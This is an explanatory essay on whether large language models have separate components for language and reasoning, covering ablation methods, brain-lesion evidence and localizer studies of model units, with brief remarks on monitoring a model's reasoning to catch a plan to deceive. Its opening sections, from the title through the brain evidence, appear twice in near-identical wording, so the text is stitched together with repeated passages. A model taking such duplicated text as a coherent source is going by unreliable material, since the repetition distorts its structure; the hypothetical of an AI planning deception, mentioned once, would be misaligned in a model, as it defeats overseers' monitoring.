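# What separate language and reasoning components in large language models would mean for safety and interpretability

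## What it means for language and reasoning to be separate inside a model

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Doing this well takes several abilities. A model needs English grammar to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is", arithmetic to continue "17 times 23 is", and some grasp of what each character knows to finish a detective story. Because the output is text in every case, it doesn't show whether the model uses one mechanism for all of these tasks or several.

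If one part of a model handled grammar and another handled inference, an engineer might be able to monitor, edit or remove the inference part without affecting the grammar. People who work on AI safety would like to do all three. Monitoring might catch a plan to deceive before the model acts on it. Editing might correct a recurring reasoning error without garbling the model's prose. Removal might leave a model that writes well but can no longer help anyone design a weapon. Whether any of this is possible depends on the kind of separation, and "separate" can mean several different things.

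### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model has several thousand entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at each token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the outputs of the components before it (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*).

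Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head can carry the fact that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model predicts the verb. The layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. If x is the vector at one position as it enters a layer with n heads, the heads add their outputs to give x + h₁ + … + hₙ, and the MLP then adds its output m. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

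Mixture-of-experts models have many MLPs in each layer instead of one. These MLPs are called experts, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. "Component" can mean a neuron, an attention head, an expert, or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of the activation vector, such as one that gets stronger whenever the subject is plural.

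The standard architecture of a large language model does not separate grammar from inference. Every component adds its output to the same running total, and any later component can use what an earlier one added. If a division exists, training produced it, and researchers have to look for it by experiment.

### Switching a component off

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component, run the model on several tasks, and see which scores fall. The difficulty is in deciding what counts as switching a component off.

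Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the method for attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 zeroed the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, and found that most contributed little. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state.

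When a model's score falls after zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, the experimenter cannot tell whether the component mattered or the zeros did the harm, as Hanna and colleagues note. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, in which a head adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. The head carries no information, but every later component has learned to work with that 100 in place. Zeroing the head may therefore badly damage the model's performance, and a careless experimenter will conclude that the head was doing something sophisticated. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes a similar effect, in which zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can push later, relevant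 components into states they do not normally enter.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over some reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output on input x into μ + δ(x), where μ is the average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For Nanda's head, δ(x) is zero, so mean ablation would change nothing, which is the correct result for a head that carries no information. A weakness of mean ablation is that the average may be a value the component never produces on any real sentence. For example, a component that outputs +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones may have a mean near 0.

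A third method replaces the activation with the one the same component produces on an altered input. The experimenter runs the model on "The key on the cabinet", saves the activations, and puts one of them into the run on "The keys on the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is", that component carried the number of the subject. Researchers call this activation patching, and it has the merit that the component really does produce the inserted value on some ordinary sentence. What it can detect depends on the pair of inputs. A component that treats both sentences alike will look idle, even if the model needs it for both. (Names vary here. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for replacement from a paired input, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) keeps that term for replacement from an independently drawn one.)

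*Thinking Sparks!* still defends zero ablation. It reports that mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another, so it deliberately uses zeros to test what happens when a group is completely removed. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. This use seems reasonable as long as readers remember that restriction.

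All of these tests measure whether the model needs a component. To test whether the component is enough on its own, researchers ablate everything else. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that still reproduces most of its performance on a task when everything outside it is ablated.

### Formal and functional competence

"Language" and "reasoning" both need definitions. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) divides what a competent speaker can do into two parts. The first, formal linguistic competence, is getting the form of language right. It covers which strings could be words (English could have a word *blick*, but not *bnick*), how parts of words combine, which words fit which positions, and how words form sentences. It also covers exceptions. For example, English does not allow "a days", but it does allow "a beautiful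 five days in New York".

Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not themselves linguistic: formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, world knowledge, social reasoning, and situation modelling, which means keeping track of what is happening as a story or conversation unfolds. Because reasoning is only one part of functional competence, an experiment on factual recall provides little evidence about inference. What people ordinarily call meaning includes both formal and functional competence, since using a word correctly counts as formal and general knowledge about the thing it names counts as functional.

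In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be near human level on form in English but uneven on function. That gap has since narrowed, and Hanna and colleagues were already reporting marked gains in reasoning from further training after models learn to predict text. The distinction between form and function does not depend on the gap, because a model could be excellent at both using one mechanism, or poor at one of them despite having a separate mechanism for each.

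### The evidence from human brains

The case for treating language and reasoning as separate comes from studies of the human brain. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews two decades of this research. Much of it uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A volunteer in the scanner reads sentences and then strings of pronounceable non-words, and the experimenter marks the areas that respond more to the sentences. This contrast, called a localizer, picks out a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond to language whether it is spoken, written or signed.

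Researchers then test the language areas on non-linguistic tasks. These areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any non-linguistic task in the review, and they respond little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and reasoning about other people's thoughts. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, extended this to logic. Guessing the rule behind a list of numbers engaged a network that handles many kinds of demanding tasks, while judging syllogisms engaged areas distinct from both that network and the language areas. So even if language is separate in the brain, different kinds of reasoning use different areas, and there is no particular reason to expect a single reasoning component in a model either.

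Brain scans show which areas respond during a task, but finding out whether the task needs those areas requires studying people with brain injuries. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. When asked to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to pictures, none of the men scored above the 50% expected from guessing, whether the sentences were spoken or written. Yet they could subtract 13 from 59 and 59 from 13 without confusing the two, and could work out expressions with nested brackets. They could handle structure in arithmetic that they could not handle in sentences. Kean and colleagues gave a standard test of completing patterns of shapes to two people with comparably severe aphasia, who scored 25 and 26 out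 of 30.

Cases like these are rare, and the same people appear in more than one study. The man known as S.A. in the 2005 study is also one of the two patients in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, and he appears to be one of the two in Kean and colleagues' study, aged 78 by then.

There is also contrary evidence. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that in earlier series of patients, global aphasia, the most extensive kind, was consistently linked with the worst difficulties with number. Fedorenko and colleagues reply that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas at once, so two abilities may fail together although they rely on different tissue, and the informative patients are those in whom one ability survives. I think this is logically right, but the argument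 depends heavily on those patients having really lost their language.

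## What it means for language and reasoning to be separate inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next in a text. Doing this well takes several kinds of ability. A model needs English grammar to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". It needs arithmetic to continue "17 times 23 is", and some grasp of what each character knows to finish a detective story. The output is text in every case, so we can't tell from the output alone whether one mechanism or several produced it.

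If one part of a model handled grammar and another handled inference, an engineer might be able to monitor, edit or remove the inference part without affecting the grammar. People who work on AI safety would like to do all three. Monitoring might detect a plan to deceive before the model acts on it. Editing might correct a faulty pattern of reasoning without garbling the model's prose. Removal might leave a model that writes well but can no longer help anyone design a weapon. Some studies report brain-like divisions in models, but "separate" can mean several different things, and whether a division would allow any of these interventions depends on which kind it is.

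### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with several thousand entries in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector at each token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream. The input to any component is therefore the sum of the outputs of the components before it (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*).

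Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token position to another. In "The keys on the cabinet", a head can carry the fact that the subject is plural from "keys" to "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. The layer's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then works on each position separately. Each of its thousands of neurons computes one number, its activation, from the incoming vector and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the stream. If x is the vector at one position entering a layer with n heads, the heads add their outputs to give x + h₁ + … + hₙ, and the MLP then adds its output m. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

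In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small network called the router picks a few of them for each token. "Component" can mean a neuron, a head, an expert or a direction in activation space. A direction is a fixed pattern across the entries of the activation vector, such as one that gets stronger whenever the subject is plural.

The standard architecture of a large language model does not assign grammar and reasoning to separate components. Each component adds its output to the same running total, which any later component can use. If a division exists, it arose during training, and researchers have to look for it by experiment.

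### Switching a component off

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off a component, run the model on several tasks, and see which scores fall. It is hard to decide what should count as switching a component off.

Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces its use on attention heads to Michel and colleagues, who tested the 144 heads of BERT, an early transformer, in 2019 and found that most contributed little. The problem with the method, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, is that there is no reason to expect zero to be a component's neutral state.

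When a model's score falls after zero ablation, which replaces a component's output with zeros, the experimenter cannot tell whether the component mattered or the zeros did the harm, as Hanna and colleagues note. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) takes an example from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the input. The head carries no information, but later components have learned to work with that 100 in place. Zeroing the head may therefore badly damage the model's performance, and a careless experimenter will conclude that the head was performing a sophisticated computation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also describes how zeroing a component that is irrelevant to a task can push later, relevant components into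 states they do not normally enter.

Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over some reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output on input x as μ + δ(x), where μ is the average and δ(x) is the part that varies with the input. Zero ablation removes both terms, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). For Nanda's head, δ(x) is zero, so mean ablation correctly changes nothing, since the head carries no information. A weakness of mean ablation is that the average may be a value the component never produces on any real sentence. For example, a component that outputs +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones may have a mean near 0.

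Another method, called activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one that the same component produces on an altered input. For example, the experimenter saves an activation from a run on "The key on the cabinet" and inserts it into a run on "The keys on the cabinet". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", that component carried the number of the subject. The advantage of this method is that the component actually produces the inserted value on an ordinary sentence. However, the results depend on the pair of inputs. If a component's activation is the same on both sentences, patching it has no effect, even if the model needs that component for both. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses "resample ablation" for replacement from a paired input, while *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) uses the term for replacement from an independently drawn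 one.

*Thinking Sparks!* still uses zero ablation to test what happens when a group of heads is completely removed, because it reports that mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group from another. It treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the group under complete removal. This use is reasonable as long as readers remember that restriction.

All of these tests show only whether the model needs a component. To test whether the component is enough on its own, researchers ablate everything else. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that still reproduces most of the model's performance on a task when everything outside the subgraph is ablated.

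### Formal and functional competence

"Language" and "reasoning" need defining as much as "off" does. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) divides a competent speaker's abilities into two kinds. The first, formal linguistic competence, is the ability to get the form of language right. It includes knowing which strings could be words (English could have a word *blick*, but not *bnick*), how parts of words combine, which words fit which slots, and how words make up sentences. It also covers unusual constructions. English allows "a beautiful five days in New York", even though it does not allow "a days".

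Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on abilities that are not themselves linguistic: formal reasoning such as logic and mathematics, world knowledge, social reasoning, and situation modelling, which means keeping track of what is happening as a story or conversation unfolds. Because reasoning is only one part of functional competence, an experiment on factual recall provides little evidence about inference. Meaning in the ordinary sense involves both formal and functional competence, because using a word correctly counts as formal competence while general knowledge about the thing it names counts as functional.

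In 2024 Mahowald and colleagues judged models to be near human level on form in English but inconsistent on function. That gap has narrowed, and Hanna and colleagues had already noted marked gains in reasoning from the further training models receive after learning to predict text. The size of the gap doesn't show whether form and function have separate mechanisms, because a model could be excellent at both using one mechanism, or poor at one of them while using two.

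### The evidence from human brains

The case for treating language and reasoning as separate comes from studies of the human brain. *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews this work. Much of it uses functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. A volunteer in the scanner reads ordinary sentences and strings of pronounceable non-words, and the experimenter marks the areas that respond more to the sentences. Neuroscientists call this contrast a localizer. It picks out a set of frontal and temporal areas, usually in the left hemisphere, that respond to speech, writing and sign.

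Once researchers have found the language areas, they test them on other tasks. These areas respond at least twice as strongly to language as to any of the non-linguistic tasks that the review compares, and they respond little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles, computer code and reasoning about other people's thoughts. *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (Kean, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines logic more closely. Guessing the rule behind a list of numbers engaged a network that serves many kinds of demanding tasks, while judging syllogisms engaged areas distinct from both that network and the language areas. So even if language is separate in the brain, reasoning is not a single thing there, and there is no particular reason to expect a single reasoning component in a model either.

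Brain scans show which areas respond during a task, but studies of brain injury are needed to show whether the task depends on those areas. *Agrammatic but numerate* (Varley, Klessinger and colleagues, 2005) describes three men with large left-hemisphere lesions and severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. When asked to match sentences such as "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" to pictures, none of them scored above chance (50 out of 100), whether the sentences were spoken or written. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and work out expressions with nested brackets, so they could handle structure in arithmetic that they could not handle in sentences. In a study by Kean and colleagues, two people with severe aphasia scored 25 and 26 out of 30 on a standard puzzle that involves completing patterns of shapes.

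Such cases are rare, and the same patients appear in more than one study. Two of the three men, S.A. and P.R., are also the patients in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*. S.A. also appears to be one of the two patients in Kean and colleagues' study, by then aged 78.

There is also contrary evidence. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* notes that earlier series of patients consistently link global aphasia, the most extensive kind, with the worst difficulties with number. Fedorenko and colleagues respond that a stroke can damage neighbouring areas together, so two abilities may fail at once even if they rely on different tissue. They argue that the informative patients are therefore those in whom one ability survives. The logic is sound, but it depends heavily on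 those patients having really lost their language.

*Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia or language delay* argues that the famous cases are mostly people who have lost grammar but kept single words, and who may still have inner speech to reason with, whereas patients with deeper language deficits reason badly. Varley and colleagues' scores fit this description, as their three men matched between 57 and 66 of 66 words to the right picture. The evidence that adults can calculate without working grammar is strong, but the evidence that they can do so without any language is weaker.

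Neuroscientists also disagree about the language network itself. Murphy and Woolnough (2024), in *The language network is topographically diverse and driven by rapid syntactic inferences*, object that Fedorenko and colleagues rely too heavily on fMRI selectivity and treat the network as uniform. Forkel and Hagoort (2024), in *Redefining language networks*, call the idea of a single, unified language network a misconception, and add that contrasting sentences with non-words is a poor way to find the areas that process word meaning. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, think the method is circular because it defines the network by its response to language and then finds it selective for language.

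The charge of circularity is only partly fair. Fedorenko and colleagues use separate data to define the areas and to measure them, and choosing areas that respond more to sentences than to non-words does not guarantee that they will respond weakly to arithmetic. The Nautilus article *We may have finally identified the brain's language network* also describes work that recovered the network from scans of people doing non-language tasks. The objection about word meaning is harder to dismiss, and it also applies to models, where researchers have used the same contrast between sentences and non-words.

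Kean and colleagues also restrict their conclusion to mature brains and leave open whether children need language to learn to reason. This limit matters more for models than for people because a language model learns most of what it knows from text. Studies of adult patients cannot show how a system trained this way will be organized internally.

### Four claims of separation

The weakest claim is *selective response*: some units respond more strongly to sentences than to sums, and others do the reverse.

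*Concentration* is the further claim that these units sit in identifiable places, such as certain attention heads or a small share of the neurons. An experimenter can always rank the neurons by how selectively they respond to sentences and take the top one per cent, even if that selectivity is weak and spread through the whole model. The resulting list is therefore evidence of concentration only if different sentences produce roughly the same list.

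In a *double dissociation*, damage to group A impairs one task and spares another, while damage to group B does the opposite. In three imaginary models, group A responds twice as strongly to sentences as to sums, and group B does the reverse, so the three models are identical in selective response. The table gives invented scores for grammar and then arithmetic, as percentages correct, on tests where guessing yields 50%.

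| Switched off | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95 / 90 | 95 / 90 | 95 / 90 |
| Group A | 55 / 88 | 60 / 58 | 94 / 89 |
| Group B | 93 / 52 | 93 / 55 | 94 / 60 |

Only model P shows a double dissociation. In model Q, arithmetic also depends on group A, although group A responds to it less. In model R, group A responds to sentences but the model can do without it, either because group A doesn't contribute to the answer or because other components compensate for its loss. Language areas in the brain can also respond to a task that doesn't require them. Judging the meaning of pictures somewhat activates these areas in healthy people, yet Fedorenko and colleagues report that patients with severe aphasia do the task normally.

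On its own, the bottom row of model Q could mean specialization, or it could equally mean that arithmetic is the more fragile task and suffers first from any damage. To tell these apart, researchers also look for the opposite pattern. Rath, Domahs and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns of linguistic and numerical performance in aphasia*, looked for both patterns in earlier studies of patients. When the studies compared numbers with single letters, some patients did better with numbers and none did better with letters. When they compared reading numbers with reading words, some patients did better with numbers and others with words, so only this comparison gives a double dissociation.

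*Independence* is the strongest claim. It means that each part does its work without needing the other. Drijvers, Small and Skipper find it implausible that a language network cut out of the brain and kept in a vat would understand text fed to it. Fedorenko and colleagues describe a language network that is distinct from the systems for reasoning but works closely with them, which is a weaker claim than independence.

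Double dissociation does not establish that two components are independent. Patients with aphasia could solve problems in digits and shapes because those problems reached their reasoning without passing through language. Kean and colleagues could not give the patients syllogisms, because syllogisms come in words. A text-only model has no input route that bypasses language. If its inference components take their input from what the grammar components have added to the residual stream, then heavy damage to the grammar components will also disrupt inference, no matter how distinct the two sets of components are.

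### What monitoring, editing and removal require

Monitoring a model's reasoning by reading its activations works only if the reasoning passes through the monitored part in a form an observer can read. Group B in model P is involved in arithmetic, but a monitor there would be useless if nobody could tell from the activations which sum the model was doing, and it would miss any inference that took another route. The monitored part doesn't have to be separate from language. A head that serves both grammar and inference may be a good place to monitor if the inference is legible there. Units that respond selectively during reasoning suggest where to look, but a unit can respond without contributing to the answer.

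Editing requires small off-target effects, meaning little change in the abilities the editor wants to leave alone. Double dissociation comes closest to testing this, but it compares only two tasks. An edit to arithmetic that spares grammar might still damage the model's handling of dates or computer code. Double dissociation also measures the effect of switching off a whole group, whereas an engineer might shift just one direction inside a shared component and disturb nothing else. An editor therefore can't tell from either overlap or a double dissociation whether an edit will be clean, and has to measure its side effects across a wide range of tasks.

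Removal has the strictest requirements, because no other part of the model can be able to support the ability, and the ability must not return easily. Finding one circuit that suffices for a task does not rule out a second. Evidence from the brain suggests caution about both requirements. Fedorenko and colleagues report that people usually recover quickly from small injuries to the language network, which suggests some redundancy, and that after damage early in childhood a language network can develop in the right hemisphere with no visible effect on behaviour. A test on the day of the injury would have shown a loss in many of these people. Similarly, model P's score of 52 shows that arithmetic fails with group B switched off, but a separate experiment would be needed to test whether the ability returns after a little more training.

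## Finding language units by contrast and switching them off

The localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas also works on language models, with few changes. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran it on 18 models of up to about 13 billion parameters. When they switched off the units it identified in ten of those models, the models' grammar collapsed. Later studies used the same method to look for reasoning units and for finer distinctions within grammar, but their results are weaker and messier.

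### From sentences to a list of units

A unit in this work is one entry of the residual stream as it leaves one layer, unlike an MLP neuron, which writes to many entries at once. Meta's LLaMA-3-8B has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 entries, so it has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units. Because the stream is a running total, switching off a unit erases whatever earlier layers have added to that entry, although later layers can write to it again.

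The model reads 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words. One of the sentences is "to the directors the problem appeared a matter of intrigue or diplomacy", and one of the strings begins "ot momp vo detlerence". Since a tokenizer may break a single non-word into several tokens, AlKhamissi and colleagues cut every input off at 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. They record the size of each unit's activation at the last token, which gives 240 values for sentences and 240 for non-words, and compare the two sets with Welch's t-test:

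t = (m_S − m_N) / √(s_S²/240 + s_N²/240)

Here m_S and m_N are the unit's average activation sizes for sentences and non-words, and s_S² and s_N² are the variances. A unit gets a high t if the gap between its two averages is large compared with how much it varies within each set. The researchers rank the units by t and keep the top 1%, which is 1,310 units in a model the size of LLaMA-3-8B.

Some units would rank in the top 1% even if none were selective for language, so they tested the chosen units on new material. On average, the units followed the same broad pattern as the brain's language areas: they responded most to ordinary sentences, less to scrambled words or to nonsense with English grammar ("the bonter melivered the perlen"), and least to scrambled non-words. They also responded less to equations and C++ code than to sentences. Random units showed no such pattern. These results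 are good evidence that the chosen units respond selectively to language.

The resemblance to the brain is limited, however. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the units to predict brain recordings from people reading sentences, and the language units did better than random ones only when few units were used. With 1% of the model's units, the size of the main lesion, the difference was not significant in a permutation test on either of the two recording datasets.

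### What the models lost

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the damaged models on three sets of language tasks. SyntaxGym tests syntax. BLiMP measures how often a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a minimally different ungrammatical one. GLUE tests broader language understanding, including judging a sentence's sentiment and whether one sentence follows from another. For comparison, they switched off the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model, using three different draws. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the ten models.

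| Switched off | SyntaxGym | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.8 | 82.7 | 56.5 |
| Top 1% of language units | 34.4 | 58.7 | 41.3 |
| Random 1% | 78.0 | 80.8 | 54.0 |

Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so a score of 58.7% means little of the ability is left, and six of the ten models fell below 57%. The models' writing also broke down. Given "The quick brown fox", all the intact models had continued "jumps over the lazy dog". With its language units switched off, LLaMA-3.1-8B produced "of An O of An O of", and Mistral-7B kept repeating "fool". With random units switched off instead, most of the models the paper quotes finished the sentence as usual, though Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, changed the dog to a lamb.

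The averages hide large differences between models. Removing just 46 units, 0.125% of the total, cut Gemma-2B's SyntaxGym score from 80% to 38%. Removing the same share from LLaMA-3.1-8B, 163 units, caused no drop, and the model still scored 73% with 655 units removed. So the units that matter for grammar are far more concentrated in some models than in others, at least as this localizer finds them.

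### Why gibberish leaves the question of reasoning open

These lesions show that the models need the units for language, but they are much weaker evidence about reasoning. A model that can only produce "of An O of An O of" will fail an arithmetic test whether its machinery for arithmetic is gone or is intact but receiving corrupted input. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Without its language units, a model can't do any task that comes in words, and every task they could set came in words. Written digits got around this problem for Varley and colleagues' patients, but they wouldn't for a text-only model, which takes them in through the same damaged residual stream.

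A double dissociation also needs a lesion that impairs reasoning and spares grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units and social units, but they tested the reasoning units only on mathematics and the social units only on stories about belief. They did not report how lesioning either group affected grammar.

A milder lesion might tell us more. With 0.25% of its units removed, LLaMA-2-13B still scored 62% on SyntaxGym, down from 83%, and 75% on BLiMP, down from 85%. If a model in that state could do arithmetic as well as before, that would be evidence that arithmetic depends less on the language units than grammar does. The closest result in the study is a breakdown of the GLUE tasks. Removing 1% of units did much more harm to judging sentence acceptability and sentiment than to two of the inference tasks. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may rely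 on other units. Scores on those tasks may also have fallen less because the intact models were already close to guessing, since their average GLUE score was only 56.5%.

### Looking for reasoning units the same way

For reasoning, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed the localizer for the brain's multiple demand network, a set of areas that become more active as almost any task gets harder. They contrasted 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15. For social reasoning, they contrasted ten stories in which a character holds a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is out of date. They ran these contrasts on ten models trained to follow instructions, two of which had also been in the language experiment.

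The effects were small and inconsistent. On multiple-choice questions from the MATH benchmark, the ten models averaged 37.5% when intact, 34.3% without their top 1% of reasoning units and 35.7% without a random 1%. Some of the intact models already scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so removing units couldn't have lowered their scores much.

AlKhamissi and colleagues expected a genuine multiple demand network to matter more on harder questions. They report this pattern in three models, but their scores by difficulty level don't support it well. One of the three, Phi-3.5-Mini, lost 14 points on the easiest questions and fewer than 5 on the hardest. This comparison doesn't confirm the prediction, but it isn't a fair test either, because the model could lose only about 7 points on the hardest questions before reaching the guessing rate.

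The evidence for social units looked more convincing in some models. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on false-belief questions fell from 79% to 64% without its social units and to 70% without random units. The paper reports an effect of this kind in four models. In Qwen2.5-3B, however, the score fell 5 points without the social units and 35 points without random units. Phi-3.5-Mini fell from 51% to 18% whichever group was switched off, while its score on true-belief questions rose from 86% to 98% without the social units. Guessing between two possible answers would score about 50%, so the lesion seems to have pushed the model towards one kind of answer instead of simply removing an ability.

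In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these two localizers much more thoroughly. Two researchers from the original study took part. The team used 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The models had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The team ran three tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, and three tests of mathematics and visual reasoning. They also added a control group, the 1% of units with the lowest activation on the localizer task, and drew 15 random sets of units for each model.

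Switching off the top units did not hurt the models significantly more than switching off the controls did. On MATH, removing the low-activation units hurt performance significantly more than removing either the top units or the random ones. The researchers also removed the units found by the arithmetic localizer and gave the models the theory-of-mind tests. On all three tests, this did more damage than removing the theory-of-mind units. A double dissociation between mathematics and social reasoning would require the theory-of-mind units to matter more on those tests.

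Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the localizers use too narrow a range of tasks, and that the output of each layer may be the wrong place to look. The contrasts may also be partly to blame, because a localizer cancels out whatever its two conditions share. Hard and easy sums both need addition, so a unit that the model uses equally for all addition gets a t near zero and drops out of the ranking, even though it may be the kind of unit the researchers want. The remaining difference may have more to do with the length of the numbers, since only the hard sums use three-digit numbers. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against these two localizers than against the existence of reasoning units. Still, researchers can't assume that a method that finds language units will also find reasoning units.

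### Units for particular rules of grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used the same method with a different contrast in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. They compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions of the same sentences, separately for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, in seven models with between 1.5 and 7.2 billion parameters. This contrast is much tighter than the original one between sentences and non-words, because the two sentences in a pair are nearly identical.

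The lists were stable, which is necessary for claiming that a phenomenon is concentrated in particular units. When the researchers split the sentence pairs for a phenomenon in half and ran the localizer on each half, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon.

The lists for different phenomena overlapped unevenly. English has several kinds of agreement, including between a subject and its verb ("the keys are"), between a determiner and its noun ("these keys") and between a reflexive pronoun and the word it refers to ("the girl hurt herself"). The lists for one kind of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, on average, with the lists for another kind, but only 6% to 8% with the lists for phenomena that don't involve agreement. The researchers found a similar pattern in Russian and Chinese. No unit in any model was on the list for all 67 phenomena,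 and the most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was on 52 lists. So, at least under this contrast, even formal competence seems to involve partly overlapping groups of units rather than a single set that every rule uses.

Switching off the top 1% of units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new examples of it by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The effect varied widely between models, with drops of 20.91 points in Gemma, 12.72 in Mistral and only 0.76 in DeepSeek. The drop was no larger for phenomena with more stable lists of units. A model can apparently respond to a violation in a very consistent set of units without depending much on them to judge the sentence.

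Switching off the chosen units also did more damage than switching off random ones when Kryvosheieva and colleagues took the top 0.5% or 5% instead of the top 1%.

Switching off the units found by contrasting sentences with non-words lowered BLiMP scores by 24 points in AlKhamissi and colleagues' models, about three times the drop from these more precisely aimed lesions of the same relative size. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the original contrast finds units that models need for handling ordinary text of any kind, and that these units have no special connection to grammar.

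### The problem of outlier units

The original lesion may have been so destructive for another reason. Some units in a transformer have unusually large activations, and later layers come to rely on them. If the localizer tends to pick these outliers, zeroing them would wreck the model, whether or not they had a specific role in language. Hanna and colleagues' warning that zeros can do harm by themselves applies especially to such units.

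The t-test gives some protection against outliers, since a unit with a huge activation that never changes has m_S equal to m_N and so a t of zero. But an outlier needs only a small, reliable shift to rank high. Suppose unit A averages 100 for sentences and 98 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 in each set, while unit B averages 1.0 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. With 240 inputs of each kind, t is about 11 for A and about 5.5 for B, so the localizer ranks A higher. Zeroing A removes a value of about 100, of which only 2 reflects the difference between sentences and non-words. A random set of units would usually miss A, so comparing the lesion with random ablation doesn't show whether the damage comes from losing that difference or from removing a large activation.

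Kryvosheieva and colleagues offer two replies for their own version of the method. In the first, they took only grammatical sentences, labelled half of them "ungrammatical" at random, and ran the localizer again. If it favoured units with large or variable activations, it should have kept finding the same ones. Instead, the lists from two halves of the data shared only 1.03% of their units, about what two random selections would share. This shows that such units don't get onto the list without a real contrast. It doesn't rule out a unit like A, which responds to the contrast but also carries a lot of other information.

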